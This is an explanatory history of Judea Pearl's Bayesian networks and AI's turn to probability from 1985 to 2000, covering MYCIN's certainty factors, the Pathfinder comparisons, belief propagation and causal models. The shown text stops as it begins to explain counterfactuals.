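# Judea Pearl's Bayesian networks and the turn to probability in artificial intelligence, 1985 to 2000

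## Why did AI avoid probability before 1985, and what changed its mind?

A Bayesian network is a graph in which arrows join variables, with a table of probabilities for each variable. It lets a computer reason under uncertainty without storing a probability for every possible combination of the variables' values. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed the idea in papers of 1985 and 1986 and in his book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988). In *Causality* (2000), he turned these graphs into models of what would happen if someone changed one of the variables.

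When Pearl began working on Bayesian networks, most researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) thought probability was impractical. They built programs from logic and from rules supplied by human experts. When the experts were unsure about a rule, the researchers attached a number to it that they had devised themselves. By 2000, probability was a standard tool in the field.

### Rules and expert systems

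Around 1980 the usual way to give a computer knowledge was to write it down as statements in logic and have the program derive their consequences. The most practical offshoot was the expert system, a program that applied specialists' if-then rules to a narrow field such as medical diagnosis. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford in the 1970s for meningitis and blood infections, became the best-known example. Allen Newell called it the "granddaddy" of expert systems in his foreword to a book on the MYCIN experiments, although the laboratory that built it preferred to give that title to DENDRAL, its earlier program for identifying chemical structures. Under one of MYCIN's roughly 450 rules, if the infection is a primary infection of the blood, the culture comes from a normally sterile site and the organism probably entered through the gut, then there is suggestive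 evidence (0.7) that the organism is *Bacteroides*.

Rules appealed to programmers because they were modular. Glenn Shafer (1985), in *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence*, explains that an engineer could add or remove a rule without redesigning the rest, and that this freedom seemed to match the flexibility of human intelligence. A probability model does not allow this, because it fixes in advance which judgements its builder must supply.

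Peter Cheeseman pointed out in *In Defense of Probability* (1985) that in logic a single valid path from premises to conclusion is enough, whereas in probability one has to find and combine every path that bears on the conclusion. Later evidence cannot undo a proof, but the next test result may overturn a 70 per cent case for an infection, so no rule about uncertain evidence is safe to apply in isolation.

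### What probability asks for

Probability in this debate meant degree of belief. Cheeseman defined it as a number between zero and one that measures how strongly someone believes a proposition, given particular evidence. On this definition, two doctors who have seen different test results can assign different probabilities to the same diagnosis without either being wrong. Many AI researchers took for granted a rival definition of probability as a frequency, the share of past cases in which an event happened.

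Bayes' theorem gives the rule for changing a belief when evidence arrives. Write P(H | E) for the probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E. Then

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E),

where P(H), the prior, is the probability of H before the evidence. Max Henrion (1986), in *Should we use Probability in Uncertain Inference Systems*, illustrates it with a man named James, whose premarital blood test comes back positive for syphilis. The test wrongly flags 1 per cent of healthy men, and the physician concludes that James has a 99 per cent chance of having the disease. But only about 1 in 10,000 men of his background have it. Among 10,000 such men the test flags the one who is ill (supposing that it misses nobody) and about 100 who are not, so the right figure for James is about 1 per cent.

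A joint distribution is hard to specify when there are many variables. It is a table that gives the probability of every combination of the variables' values. For n propositions, each true or false, the table has 2^n entries, and because they must sum to one, its builder has to supply 2^n − 1 numbers. One disease and thirty symptoms require more than two billion numbers.

The standard solution is to assume conditional independence. A and B are independent given C if, once C is known, learning B does not change the probability of A. If the thirty symptoms are independent of one another given the presence or absence of the disease, then 61 numbers are enough, one for the prior and two for each symptom. But the assumption can be badly wrong. Henrion describes a listener who hears on several radio and television stations that the accident at Chernobyl has killed thousands of people, and who grows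 more confident with each report. The listener then learns that every station relied on the same unconfirmed telephone interview, so treating the reports as independent counted one weak source several times.

### The objections and the replies

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, two leading advocates of logic in AI, shaped the field's attitude to probability in 1969. They accepted that programs would eventually have to handle statements about probability, but objected to attaching a number to every statement because the information needed to assign the numbers is not ordinarily available. Cheeseman answered that this objection assumes probability means frequency. A doctor will rarely find enough past patients with exactly the same combination of symptoms to calculate a frequency, but she can still hold a degree of belief and revise it. This reply seems right, although it means relying on expert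 judgement instead of records. Certainty factors also needed numbers from experts.

The size of the table was a harder problem. Cheeseman proposed using the principle of maximum entropy, which fills in the missing probabilities by spreading uncertainty as evenly as the known facts allow. Conditional independence is its most common special case. Henrion objected that the general method takes too much computation to be practical with more than a few propositions. He was more hopeful about Pearl's suggestion that people's knowledge of dependencies forms a sparse network, in which most variables have no direct link. If so, an expert can first make the fairly easy qualitative judgement of which variables depend directly on which others, then supply numbers only for those links.

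Some researchers also held that people do not reason by probability, and that programs should copy people. Paul Cohen made this case forcefully in 1985, and psychologists had ample evidence that people do not reason this way. Henrion accepted that evidence but disagreed that programs should copy people. Anyone who builds a system to advise on treatment should care about the quality of its advice, and copying people can make that advice worse. James's physician reasons as people normally do, by asking how closely James resembles a typical patient with syphilis, and he is wrong by a factor of about a hundred.

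### Certainty factors and other substitutes

MYCIN's builders wanted to express doubt and keep their rules modular. They therefore gave each rule a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how far the evidence changes belief in the conclusion. A factor of 1 means that the evidence proves the conclusion, −1 that it disproves it, and 0 that it makes no difference. When two rules with factors x and y bear on the same conclusion, MYCIN combines them into one:

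- x + y − xy, if both are positive;
- x + y + xy, if both are negative;
- (x + y) / (1 − the smaller of |x| and |y|), if their signs differ.

David Heckerman's *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) gives an example in which liking parties counts 0.8 towards being an extrovert and liking solo backpacking trips counts −0.5. Together they give 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. If being an extrovert counts 0.4 towards doing social work, MYCIN multiplies 0.6 by 0.4 to get 0.24. But if the backpacking is the only known fact, MYCIN treats the negative first link as zero, so the belief about social work does not change, even if introverts are less inclined to such work. Heckerman's probabilistic version, which includes a factor of −0.4 for people who are not extroverts, gives −0.2.

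Researchers had other substitutes for probability. Default logic lets a program assume what is normally true, such as that a particular bird can fly, and withdraw that conclusion when given the information that the bird is a penguin. Fuzzy logic allows a statement such as "Mary is young" to be true to a degree. The theory of belief functions, or Dempster-Shafer theory, defines the support for a statement as the probability that the evidence establishes it, and does not automatically count the rest as support for its negation. But according to *The Rational and Computational Scope of Probabilistic Rule-Based Expert Systems*, from the later 1980s, certainty factors were the most widely used method in applied systems, largely because commercial toolkits such as Texas Instruments' Personal Consultant had them built in.

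Certainty factors were popular, but their original definition had a flaw. Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan had defined them in terms of probability. When evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis, the factor is the rise as a share of the distance left to 1. When evidence lowers it, the factor is negative, and its size is the fall as a share of the distance to 0. Heckerman showed that this definition makes belief depend on the order in which evidence arrives, so the order of a patient's laboratory results can determine whether a hypothesis ends up probably true or probably false. For example, if the probability starts at 0.4, evidence with a factor of +0.7 raises it to 0.82, and evidence with a factor of −0.5 then halves it to 0.41. If the same evidence arrives in reverse order, the probability first falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76.

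The fault lies in the definition, because MYCIN's combining rule gives 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 in either order. MYCIN's builders could not derive that rule from the definition and had offered it as an approximation. Heckerman therefore started from the properties the builders wanted, treated them as axioms, and asked which probabilistic quantities satisfy them. Infinitely many do, and one of them reproduces MYCIN's combining rule exactly. All of them are functions of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

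Under this reading, a rule can keep one fixed factor, whatever else the program has learned, only if the items of evidence are conditionally independent both given the hypothesis and given its negation. The modularity that had drawn programmers to rules depended on this strong assumption about the world, which nobody had written down. The assumption cannot hold in general when exactly one of three or more competing diagnoses is true, and MYCIN contained such sets of diagnoses.

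Yet MYCIN performed as well as specialists. Heckerman suggests that how precisely it handled uncertainty may not have mattered much, and cites a sensitivity analysis in which changes to the certainty factors had little effect on performance. But MYCIN's own builders had compared their method of combining certainty factors with a probabilistic model in 1975, and the results were less reassuring. By Henrion's account, strong evidence came out on average about half as strong as it should have, and in a quarter of the cases the factor moved in the wrong direction. Understating the strength of evidence did little harm in a program that only ranked its conclusions against one another. The errors of direction are more worrying, particularly since other engineers were applying the method in new fields without repeating the comparison.

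### The dispute of 1985

Defenders of probability felt that the rest of the field was not giving them a fair hearing, so they organised their own meeting. The first conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence took place in Los Angeles on 10–12 July 1985, according to rankdblp's *UAI '85*. ML Anthology's *UAI 1985* lists 37 papers, including one by Pearl, Heckerman's on certainty factors and several by opponents of probability. In *Uncertainty in artificial intelligence*, Simon Parsons (1994), a self-described non-probabilist, recalls heated debates in the early years.

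Cheeseman took the extreme position. *In Defense of Probability*, which he presented at the main international AI conference that same year, declared the new schemes unnecessary because "probability is all that is needed". He thought each scheme had grown out of a difficulty that existed only in its inventor's mind. One supposed difficulty was that a single number cannot distinguish knowledge from ignorance. Cheeseman answered with the example of two dice, one normal and one loaded towards an unknown face. The probability of a six on the next throw is 1/6 for both, but a run of throws would hardly change it for the normal die and might change it a great deal for the loaded one.

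Lotfi Zadeh, the inventor of fuzzy logic, thought that probability was not expressive enough. In *Is Probability Theory Sufficient for Dealing with Uncertainty in AI*, Zadeh (1985) asked how it could represent "it is very likely that Mary is young", where both "likely" and "young" are vague, and how one could then infer the likelihood that Mary is not very young. Cheeseman (1985), in *Probabilistic vs. Fuzzy Reasoning*, replied that fuzzy approaches use the same representation as the corresponding probabilistic ones, and that where the calculations differ, the probabilistic one makes fewer assumptions. This does not fully answer Zadeh's point about vague words. Henrion, who sided with Cheeseman, conceded that probabilists had mostly ignored vagueness in language, but noted that there was little experimental evidence that the alternatives modelled it any better.

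Shafer's dissent was subtler. Suppose that Fred, who speaks truthfully 80 per cent of the time and otherwise says whatever comes into his head, announces that the streets are slippery. A belief function gives 0.8 for "slippery" and 0 for "not slippery", because the announcement is a reason to believe that the streets are slippery and no reason to believe that they are not. A Bayesian needs two more numbers, the prior probability that the streets are slippery and the probability that a careless remark of Fred's happens to be true. If both are one half, Bayes' theorem gives 0.9. Shafer accepted this argument where evidence supports the extra numbers. Where nobody knows how often Fred's careless remarks are accurate, he found the simpler belief-function argument more convincing, and he denied that there was a hidden "correct" probability it ought to match.

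The central disagreement was over whether a rational person must always have a probability. Cheeseman and the statistician Dennis Lindley thought so. In *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, Lindley (1987) challenged anyone to name something that the rival methods could do and probability could not do better. Shafer disagreed. He expected Bayesian systems to find a niche in routine, repetitive work, and belief functions to find one where each case is an unusual mixture of circumstances. He also granted that his own theory was only somewhat more modular than Bayes, since it too requires judging whether items of evidence are independent.

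### A comparison on lymph nodes

Many system builders thought the argument was pointless because they believed the choice of method hardly affected a real program's performance. Heckerman (1988), in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, tested that belief on Pathfinder, an expert system for diagnosing lymph node diseases from biopsies. The system covered 51 diseases and more than 130 features that a pathologist might observe.

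One expert pathologist supplied the numbers that all three methods used: the prior probability of each disease and the probability of each feature given each disease. "Simple Bayes" applied Bayes' theorem on the assumption that features are independent given the disease. The "odds-likelihood" method, a close relative of certainty factors, also assumed that features are independent given the absence of the disease. Heckerman's group had devised the third method, "naive Dempster-Shafer", under the influence of belief functions before its members knew much about the subject.

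Heckerman drew 26 cases at random from a library of difficult referrals, with no diagnosis repeated. A junior pathologist recorded the features of each biopsy. The expert then saw the three sets of results in random order, rated each from 0 to 10, and gave his own probabilities for the diseases. For a second measure, Heckerman asked the expert how bad it would be to have one disease and be diagnosed with another, and expressed the answers in micromorts, or one-in-a-million chances of death. He could then calculate how much each method's errors would harm a patient, compared with the best diagnosis according to the expert's own probabilities.

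| Method | Expert's mean rating (0–10) | Cases with the best diagnosis | Mean cost of errors (micromorts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 8.52 | 17 of 24 | 831 |
| Odds-likelihood | 7.33 | 17 of 24 | 831 |
| Naive Dempster-Shafer | 0.03 | 12 of 24 | 10,587 |

Using the third method instead of the first would have been as bad for an average patient as an extra 1-in-100 risk of death, so the choice of method can matter a great deal. These figures can't be used to judge Shafer's theory, however, because the group's scheme had faults of its own. It counted a disease's prior probability again with every observation, and it left a disease's score unchanged when an observation ruled that disease out.

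The evidence for a difference between simple Bayes and the relative of certainty factors is much weaker. The two methods led to equally good diagnoses, and the difference in the expert's ratings was significant only at the 0.07 level. Heckerman also excluded two of the 26 cases. In those cases, the expert found the recorded features confusing, and both methods gave every disease a belief of zero. The table therefore leaves out this failure of the probabilistic method. Heckerman warned against extending the results beyond lymph nodes.

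In five of the 24 cases, the expert preferred the odds-likelihood results to those of simple Bayes. Heckerman traced this to subtle dependencies between features. Simple Bayes ignored these dependencies and counted related features as separate evidence, much as in the example of the radio reports about Chernobyl. To correct this, a later version of Pathfinder represented the dependencies in a Bayesian network.

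### How far the turn went

By 1993 the dispute had become less heated. Parsons reports that the probabilists at that year's conference thought they had won, because their methods had become both efficient to compute and expressive enough for any situation. Their former opponents thought the two sides had agreed to respect each other. The programme partly supported the second view, since it still included fuzzy relations and Dempster's rule. But Shortliffe, the creator of MYCIN, had by then changed his position. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, he and Heckerman concluded that belief networks, Pearl's other name for Bayesian networks, overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors.

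Over the rest of the decade, probability moved into textbooks and products. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig devoted a whole part of their 1995 AI textbook to uncertain reasoning, and Microsoft used Bayesian networks in the help and troubleshooting features of its software. Engineers at IBM and elsewhere had been using statistical models of sounds and word sequences for speech recognition since the 1970s, independently of the dispute over expert systems. Logic remained dominant in hardware verification, databases and much of automated planning. Large neural networks, which engineers train on data rather than build from an expert's judgements, have since become the main approach in AI.

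Pearl played a large part in the turn to probability, but so did others. Cheeseman and Lindley made the philosophical case, Heckerman exposed the assumptions inside the most popular alternative, and geneticists and physicists had drawn graphs of probabilistic relations decades earlier. None of this answered the objection that had kept practitioners away, that working with a full joint distribution took too much computation. Pearl was already developing an answer in 1983, when he and Jin Kim published a scheme that kept all the beliefs in a network consistent while each variable exchanged information only with its neighbours. At first it worked only on graphs with no more than one path between any two variables.

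## How does a Bayesian network represent and update beliefs?

To avoid the enormous table, Pearl drew on an observation about people. In *Bayesian Networks*, Pearl (1985) noted that someone who is reluctant to estimate the probability of A given B will usually say without hesitation whether A and B are dependent given C. For example, a doctor may not know how probable a fever is in a patient with a rash, but she can say whether the rash still affects that probability once she knows the patient has measles. Pearl inferred that human knowledge consists mainly of such judgements of dependence, together with probabilities for small groups of related facts. He reported no experiment to support this, but his method needs only the weaker assumption that an expert can say which variables directly influence which others.

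### From a graph to a joint distribution

To build a network, the expert puts the variables in some order, normally causes before effects, and adds them to the graph one at a time. For each new variable she picks out the earlier ones that influence it directly. These are its parents. Once she knows their values, the remaining earlier variables must give her no further information about the new one. She draws an arrow from each parent and fills in a table with the new variable's probabilities for each setting of its parents. The joint distribution is then the product of one entry from each table:

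P(x1, ..., xn) = product over all i of P(xi | parents of xi).

This factorization follows from the chain rule, which holds for any joint distribution. The rule multiplies the probability of x1 by that of x2 given x1, then by that of x3 given x1 and x2, and so on. Conditional independence lets the expert condition each variable only on its parents.

Pearl (1986), in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, gives an example with six variables:

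P(x1, ..., x6) = P(x1) P(x2 | x1) P(x3 | x1) P(x4 | x1, x2) P(x5 | x2, x3) P(x6 | x5).

If every variable is either true or false, each table needs one number for each combination of its parents' values. That makes one number for x1, two each for x2, x3 and x6, and four each for x4 and x5, or 15 in all. The full joint table needs 63. With thirty such variables and at most two parents each, the network needs no more than 120 numbers, while the full joint table needs more than a billion.

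The formula also keeps the expert's probabilities consistent. If she instead gave joint probabilities for x1 with x2, x2 with x3, and x1 with x3, Pearl points out that the three judgements would normally be inconsistent, so that no joint distribution would fit them all, while two of them would leave many distributions possible. In a network, any tables whose rows sum to one define exactly one joint distribution, so she can judge each variable separately. The independences she expresses in the graph also hold whatever numbers she puts in the tables. In the six-variable graph, for example, x6 gives no new information about x3 once she knows x5.

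The saving depends on ordering the variables well. Pearl imagines several independent coins and a detector that goes off if any of them lands heads. If the coins come first, the graph needs one arrow from each coin to the detector. If the detector comes first, every variable needs a link to every other, because the coins become dependent once the detector's state is known. The saving also shrinks when a variable has many parents, since twenty true-or-false parents require a table with more than a million rows. To avoid such tables, Pearl used standard patterns such as the "noisy OR", in which each cause can produce the effect on its own with some probability, so the expert supplies only roughly one number per parent.

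### Reading independence off the graph

The graph also implies independences that the expert never stated. The rule for finding them is d-separation, which Pearl (2014), in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, illustrates with a pavement. The season influences whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler each influence whether the pavement is wet, and a wet pavement may be slippery. Arrows can meet at a middle variable in three ways:

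- In a chain, such as rain → wet → slippery, the ends are dependent until one knows the middle. If the pavement is certainly wet, news of rain does not change the probability that it is slippery.
- With a common cause, such as rain ← season → sprinkler, the ends are again dependent until one knows the middle. A running sprinkler suggests a dry season and hence less rain, but it suggests nothing about rain to someone who already knows the season.
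- With a common effect, such as rain → wet ← sprinkler, the pattern reverses. This path creates no dependence until one learns that the pavement is wet, or learns of some consequence of its being wet.

In general, a set of known variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or a common cause whose middle variable is in the set. The set also blocks a path that contains a common effect if neither the effect nor anything downstream of it is in the set. If the set blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given the set.

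Rain and the sprinkler, for instance, are independent given the season. Knowing the season blocks the path that connects them through it, and the path through the pavement stays blocked while the pavement's condition is unknown. Learning that someone has slipped opens the second path and makes the two dependent.

Verma and Pearl proved in *Causal Networks* that the rule is sound, meaning that every independence it finds holds in the distribution. Conversely, if a path between two variables stays open, some set of probability tables for that graph makes them dependent. A computer can check the rule in time proportional to the number of arrows, without using any probabilities.

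### Explaining away

The common effect also gave Pearl his best argument against rule-based systems. In his 1986 paper, a neighbour telephones Mr Holmes at work to say she has heard his burglar alarm. On the drive home he hears a radio report of an earthquake and remembers that an earthquake recently set the alarm off. Burglaries and earthquakes are unrelated, but the report makes a burglary less likely because it "explains away" the alarm.

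As an invented example, suppose that an alarm rings if and only if there is a burglary or an earthquake, and that each independently has a probability of 0.1 on any night. Out of 100 typical nights, ten have a burglary and ten have an earthquake, including one with both, so the alarm rings on 19. Ten of those 19 nights have a burglary, so hearing the alarm raises belief in a burglary from 0.10 to 0.53. Only one of the ten earthquake nights has a burglary, so then learning of an earthquake lowers the belief back to 0.10. If earthquakes set off the alarm only some of the time, the belief would fall but stay above 0.10.

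In *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, Pearl (1988) argued that rules applied one at a time cannot retract a belief in this way. Such a program applies a rule regardless of what else it knows, which would be safe in logic, and then uses the conclusion without keeping track of where it came from. Heckerman's *The Certainty Factor Model* expresses Holmes's situation as rules, one of which leads from the alarm to a burglary with a certainty factor of 0.99. If a rule leading from an earthquake to the alarm is added, the radio report makes the program more certain of the alarm and therefore of a burglary. Lecture slides from UC Irvine attribute this problem to rules that run from effects to causes.

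An engineer could rewrite the rule as "if alarm and no earthquake, then burglary". But she would have to think of every other innocent cause of an alarm and revise the rule for each one. Heckerman and Horvitz argue in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* that uncertain rules are modular in syntax but rarely in meaning. To add earthquakes to a network, the engineer supplies their prior probability and revises the probability table for the alarm. The probability of a burglary can then be calculated using the laws of probability.

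### Passing messages

Belief propagation answers questions without expanding the compact table, using only messages between neighbouring variables. Pearl's 1986 example is a murder with three suspects, one of whom is certainly guilty. The killer's identity influences whose fingerprints are on the weapon, and these influence what the laboratory finds, so the graph is the chain killer → last holder → laboratory report. The killer was the last to hold the weapon with probability 0.8, and each of the other two suspects with probability 0.1.

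Pearl's arrows run from cause to effect, whereas MYCIN's rules ran from evidence to hypothesis. He thought people judge probabilities more reliably in the causal direction. For example, how often a suspect's print produces a certain reading depends only on the laboratory's procedure, while how often that reading comes from the suspect's print also depends on how many other people have similar prints.

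The laboratory reports (0.80, 0.60, 0.50), which says how well the print matches each suspect in turn. These numbers need not sum to one, since the examiner judges each suspect separately. The other testimony supports the three suspects as last holder to the degrees (0.60, 0.30, 0.10). To combine the two, the program multiplies them term by term and gets (0.48, 0.18, 0.05). Dividing by the total, 0.71, gives the updated beliefs (0.676, 0.254, 0.070). The same operation works at every variable in a tree:

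belief = support from below × support from above, rescaled to sum to one.

Support from below comes from evidence about the variable's effects, and support from above comes from everything else. The two can be multiplied because the two sets of evidence are independent given the variable's value. A report from a second, independent laboratory would add another factor to the product.

The program must next work out what the fingerprints imply about the killer. For each suspect, it supposes that he is guilty and averages the laboratory's numbers using the probabilities of who held the weapon last. For suspect 1 this gives

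0.8 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.75.

The same sum gives 0.61 for suspect 2 and 0.54 for suspect 3, so the message passed up to the killer variable is (0.75, 0.61, 0.54). This message distinguishes less sharply between the suspects than the report does, because the killer may not have been the last to touch the weapon. Pearl continues the example with different testimony, which makes the initial beliefs about the killer (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Multiplying these by the message and rescaling gives (0.84, 0.085, 0.076).

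Many researchers had feared that two-way reasoning of this kind would be circular. Stronger suspicion of a person makes it more likely that his prints are on the weapon, which would strengthen the suspicion again, and so on endlessly. Pearl kept support from above and support from below separate, so that no piece of evidence could return to its source and be counted twice. The message that travels up a link contains only evidence from below it, and the message that travels down contains only evidence from above it. In the murder case, the upward message used the laboratory report and the table for the link, but not the testimony. When the killer variable sends a message back down, it leaves out whatever came up from the fingerprints.

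It is easy to count the same evidence twice, and Pearl does so in his own example. Suspect 1 produces an alibi, which Pearl represents by the message (0.10, 1, 1). Multiplying the initial beliefs, the fingerprint message and the alibi message gives (0.343, 0.349, 0.309) after rescaling, which puts suspect 2 narrowly ahead. The paper prints (0.404, 0.333, 0.263), with suspect 1 still ahead, because it multiplies the fingerprint message by beliefs that already included it.

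If each variable has its own processor, the beliefs settle in time proportional to the length of the longest path in the network. The order in which the processors act does not affect the result. New evidence does not change the tables, so the expert's original judgements remain valid.

### Loops and the cost of exact answers

The method is exact only if at most one path, ignoring the direction of the arrows, joins any two variables. Pearl's six-variable graph doesn't meet this condition, because x1 reaches x5 through both x2 and x3. If a program runs the method on a graph with a loop like this, messages may circulate indefinitely, and the beliefs may settle on wrong values or never settle. Engineers have since used propagation on such graphs as an approximation, but anyone who wanted exact answers in the 1980s needed another method.

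One remedy is conditioning, which splits the problem into cases. If the program assumes that x1 is false, the loop breaks and ordinary propagation works. The program then repeats the calculation assuming x1 is true and takes a weighted average of the two results. The weights must be the probabilities of the two cases given the evidence. Pearl's 1985 paper used the prior probabilities instead, an error his 1986 paper corrected. Each additional variable that the program must fix doubles the number of runs, so fixing ten takes 1,024 runs. Suermondt and Cooper, in *Probabilistic Inference in Multiply Connected Belief Networks Using Loop Cutsets*, showed that even finding the best set of variables to fix is intractable in general, and offered a quick method for finding a small one.

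Sampling estimates probabilities instead of computing them exactly. The program starts with a value for every variable, keeps the observed ones fixed and repeatedly redraws each of the others at random. For each draw it needs only the current values of the variable's parents, its children and its children's other parents. Over a long run, the share of draws in which a variable is true approaches its probability, but Pearl warned that the run usually has to be very long.

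Clustering became one of the most popular ways to get exact answers. Pearl had suggested merging the variables in a loop into one compound variable, which works for small loops but produces huge tables for larger ones. Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter (1988), in *Local Computations with Probabilities on Graphical Structures*, found a systematic way to keep the clusters small. Their procedure links any two parents of the same child, drops the arrowheads and adds further links until every loop of four or more variables has a link between two variables that are not next to each other in the loop. The resulting groups of fully linked variables form a tree, and neighbouring groups pass messages until they give the same probabilities for the variables they share. In Pearl's graph, the only new link joins x2 and x3. The groups are then {x1, x2, x4}, {x1, x2, x3}, {x2, x3, x5} and {x5, x6}, so no table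 needs more than eight entries.

The computation this method needs grows exponentially with the size of the largest group, and no algorithm is likely to remove the problem altogether. Cooper (1990), in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks*, proved that exact inference is NP-hard in general, which means it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that stays fast as the problems grow. The proof is possible because a network can represent a logical formula, with a coin toss for each variable and a final node that is true only when the formula is true. Deciding whether that node has a probability above zero of being true means deciding whether some combination of values for the variables makes the formula true, which is a standard example of a hard problem.

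Calculating probabilities therefore takes too much computation in some networks, as critics had long complained, but not in many useful ones. An engineer can estimate from the graph how much computation a network needs before running anything, and use an approximation if it is too much.

### Pathfinder with and without a network

Heckerman's *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (1991) tested whether representing dependencies between features improved a real program. Pathfinder III ignored these dependencies, using the simple Bayes method from his earlier comparison with probabilities that the expert had reassessed. Pathfinder IV used a Bayesian network. Heckerman took 53 cases in sequence from a library of referrals, and a pathologist who was not the system's expert entered the features she saw into both versions. The expert then rated the two sets of probabilities for each case without knowing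 which version had produced them. As before, Heckerman also calculated the harm in micromorts from each version's errors, using the expert's probabilities as the standard.

| | Pathfinder III | Pathfinder IV |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's mean rating (0–10) | 7.99 | 8.94 |
| Cases with the best diagnosis | 47 of 53 | 50 of 53 |
| Mean cost of errors (micromorts) | 340 | 16 |

The difference in ratings was significant at the 0.007 level. The twentyfold difference in cost is less certain, because it rests on the few cases in which a version chose the wrong diagnosis, and it reached only the 0.08 level. The judge had also supplied the knowledge in both versions, so the test measured how faithfully each reproduced his beliefs. Heckerman did not judge the versions against the patients' true diagnoses because, when he had done so in a separate study, a non-expert's mistakes in recognising features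 had completely hidden the difference between them. A hospital without a specialist at the microscope might therefore have gained more from better observation than from a better network.

Only part of the gain came from the dependencies themselves. Heckerman examined the 12 cases in which the expert rated Pathfinder IV higher by more than 1.5 points. In three of them, the pathologist had entered features that depended on one another, and Pathfinder IV handled them correctly. In five others, the network helped indirectly. For example, the expert gave better probabilities for the colour of large cells when he could first assume what kind of cells they were. Some of the remaining improvement came from a new way of grouping diseases while assessing probabilities, and some from what the expert had learned since building Pathfinder III.

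Building the network also gave some reason to doubt Pearl's observation about human judgement. Heckerman and the expert first tried to draw the dependencies for the whole field directly, and failed. They succeeded only after Heckerman devised a method in which the expert considered two similar diseases at a time and a program combined the small graphs into a large one. Pathfinder IV took about 40 hours more to build than Pathfinder III. Heckerman calculated that the improvement would repay this extra work after three cases, at the value the expert put on small risks to his own life.

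The network also made the program slower. Pathfinder IV updated its probabilities in less than a second for most features, but it needed almost 20 minutes for some features in its largest cluster of dependent features. Its algorithm used brute force within each cluster, and Heckerman's group was considering replacing it with conditioning or with Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter's method.

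## What does a causal model say that a Bayesian network does not?

A Bayesian network can be used to calculate how an observation should change beliefs, but it is not enough to predict the result of an action. Pearl (2019), in *Probabilistic Reasoning*, shows this with a network of a single arrow. Fire → Smoke, with tables for P(fire) and P(smoke | fire), gives the same joint distribution as Smoke → Fire, with tables for P(smoke) and P(fire | smoke) that follow from the first pair by Bayes' theorem. Putting out the fire will stop the smoke, but clearing the smoke will not put out the fire. Only the first arrow fits those facts, and the joint distribution gives no reason to prefer it.

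Pearl did not distinguish causal models from Bayesian networks in his 1988 book. In an interview, *Causal Inference* (2022), he said of that period, "We believed we were doing statistics, not causation." But he and his colleagues had drawn their arrows from causes to effects, so d-separation and their other results still applied once he began to treat the arrows as causal claims. Probability alone could not express such claims. Pearl points out in *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect* (2009) that the language of probability lets us write that mud and rain are dependent, but we cannot use it to write that mud does not cause rain.

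### Equations and interventions

In *Causality* (2000), Pearl represented causes with equations. A structural causal model has one for each variable:

xi = fi(parents of xi, ui),

where ui stands for the unobserved factors that also affect Xi. The book's opening chapter, *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, describes the equation as a recipe for the value that nature would give Xi under every setting of its parents and the unobserved factors. Unlike an equation in algebra, it works in one direction only. In algebra one may rewrite y = 2x as x = y/2. In a structural causal model the first means that Y responds to X, and the second that X responds to Y.

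An intervention, do(X = x), sets X to x from outside. The model represents this by replacing the equation for X with X = x and leaving every other equation unchanged. In the example, fire depends only on unobserved factors, and smoke depends on fire. Clearing the smoke replaces the equation for smoke, so the fire burns as before. Putting out the fire replaces the equation for fire. The equation for smoke still holds, so there is no smoke.

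If the unobserved factors are independent of one another, the equations produce a joint distribution that obeys the product formula for Bayesian networks. The intervention do(Xj = x) removes one factor from that product:

P(x1, ..., xn | do(Xj = x)) = product over all i except j of P(xi | parents of xi)

for every combination of values in which Xj equals x, and zero for every other combination. The missing factor described how Xj depended on its parents, which no longer have any say. An observation that Xj = x leaves all the factors in place, and so also changes beliefs about the causes of Xj. The formula needs only the graph and the tables. Someone who knows that the arrows are causal can therefore predict the effect of an intervention without knowing the equations.

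Several parts of this theory are older than Pearl's work. The geneticist Sewall Wright drew diagrams of causes and effects around 1920 to study the fur patterns of guinea pigs. When critics accused him of extracting causation from correlation, he replied that his conclusions came from correlations combined with causal assumptions. In 1960 the economists Robert Strotz and Herman Wold "wiped out" equations from a model to simulate fixing a price. The epidemiologist James Robins derived a formula in 1986 for the effect of a sequence of treatments, and in the early 1990s Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines derived the same formula by removing arrows from a graph. In *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, Pearl (1995) says that their work inspired much of his own. He went beyond it mainly by dealing with unmeasured causes.

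### Three questions about a sprinkler

An invented example uses the earlier graph of the season, rain and a sprinkler, with grass in place of the pavement. The grass is wet if and only if it rains or the sprinkler is on.

| | Dry season | Rainy season |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the season | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability that the sprinkler is on | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability of rain | 0.1 | 0.6 |

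A gardener who has lost track of the season sees that the sprinkler is off. This is evidence for the rainy season, because

P(dry | off) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2.

With the sprinkler off, the grass is wet only if it rains, so

P(wet | off) = 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.50.

Now suppose that she switches the sprinkler off herself, whatever it was doing before. Her action is no evidence about the season. Removing the factor P(sprinkler | season) leaves each season with a probability of 0.5:

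P(wet | do(off)) = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35.

If she used the first figure to decide whether to switch the sprinkler off, she would overestimate the chance of the grass being wet afterwards.

A third question is about the past. Yesterday the sprinkler was on and the grass was wet. Would the grass have been wet if the sprinkler had been off? Pearl answers such counterfactual questions in three steps:

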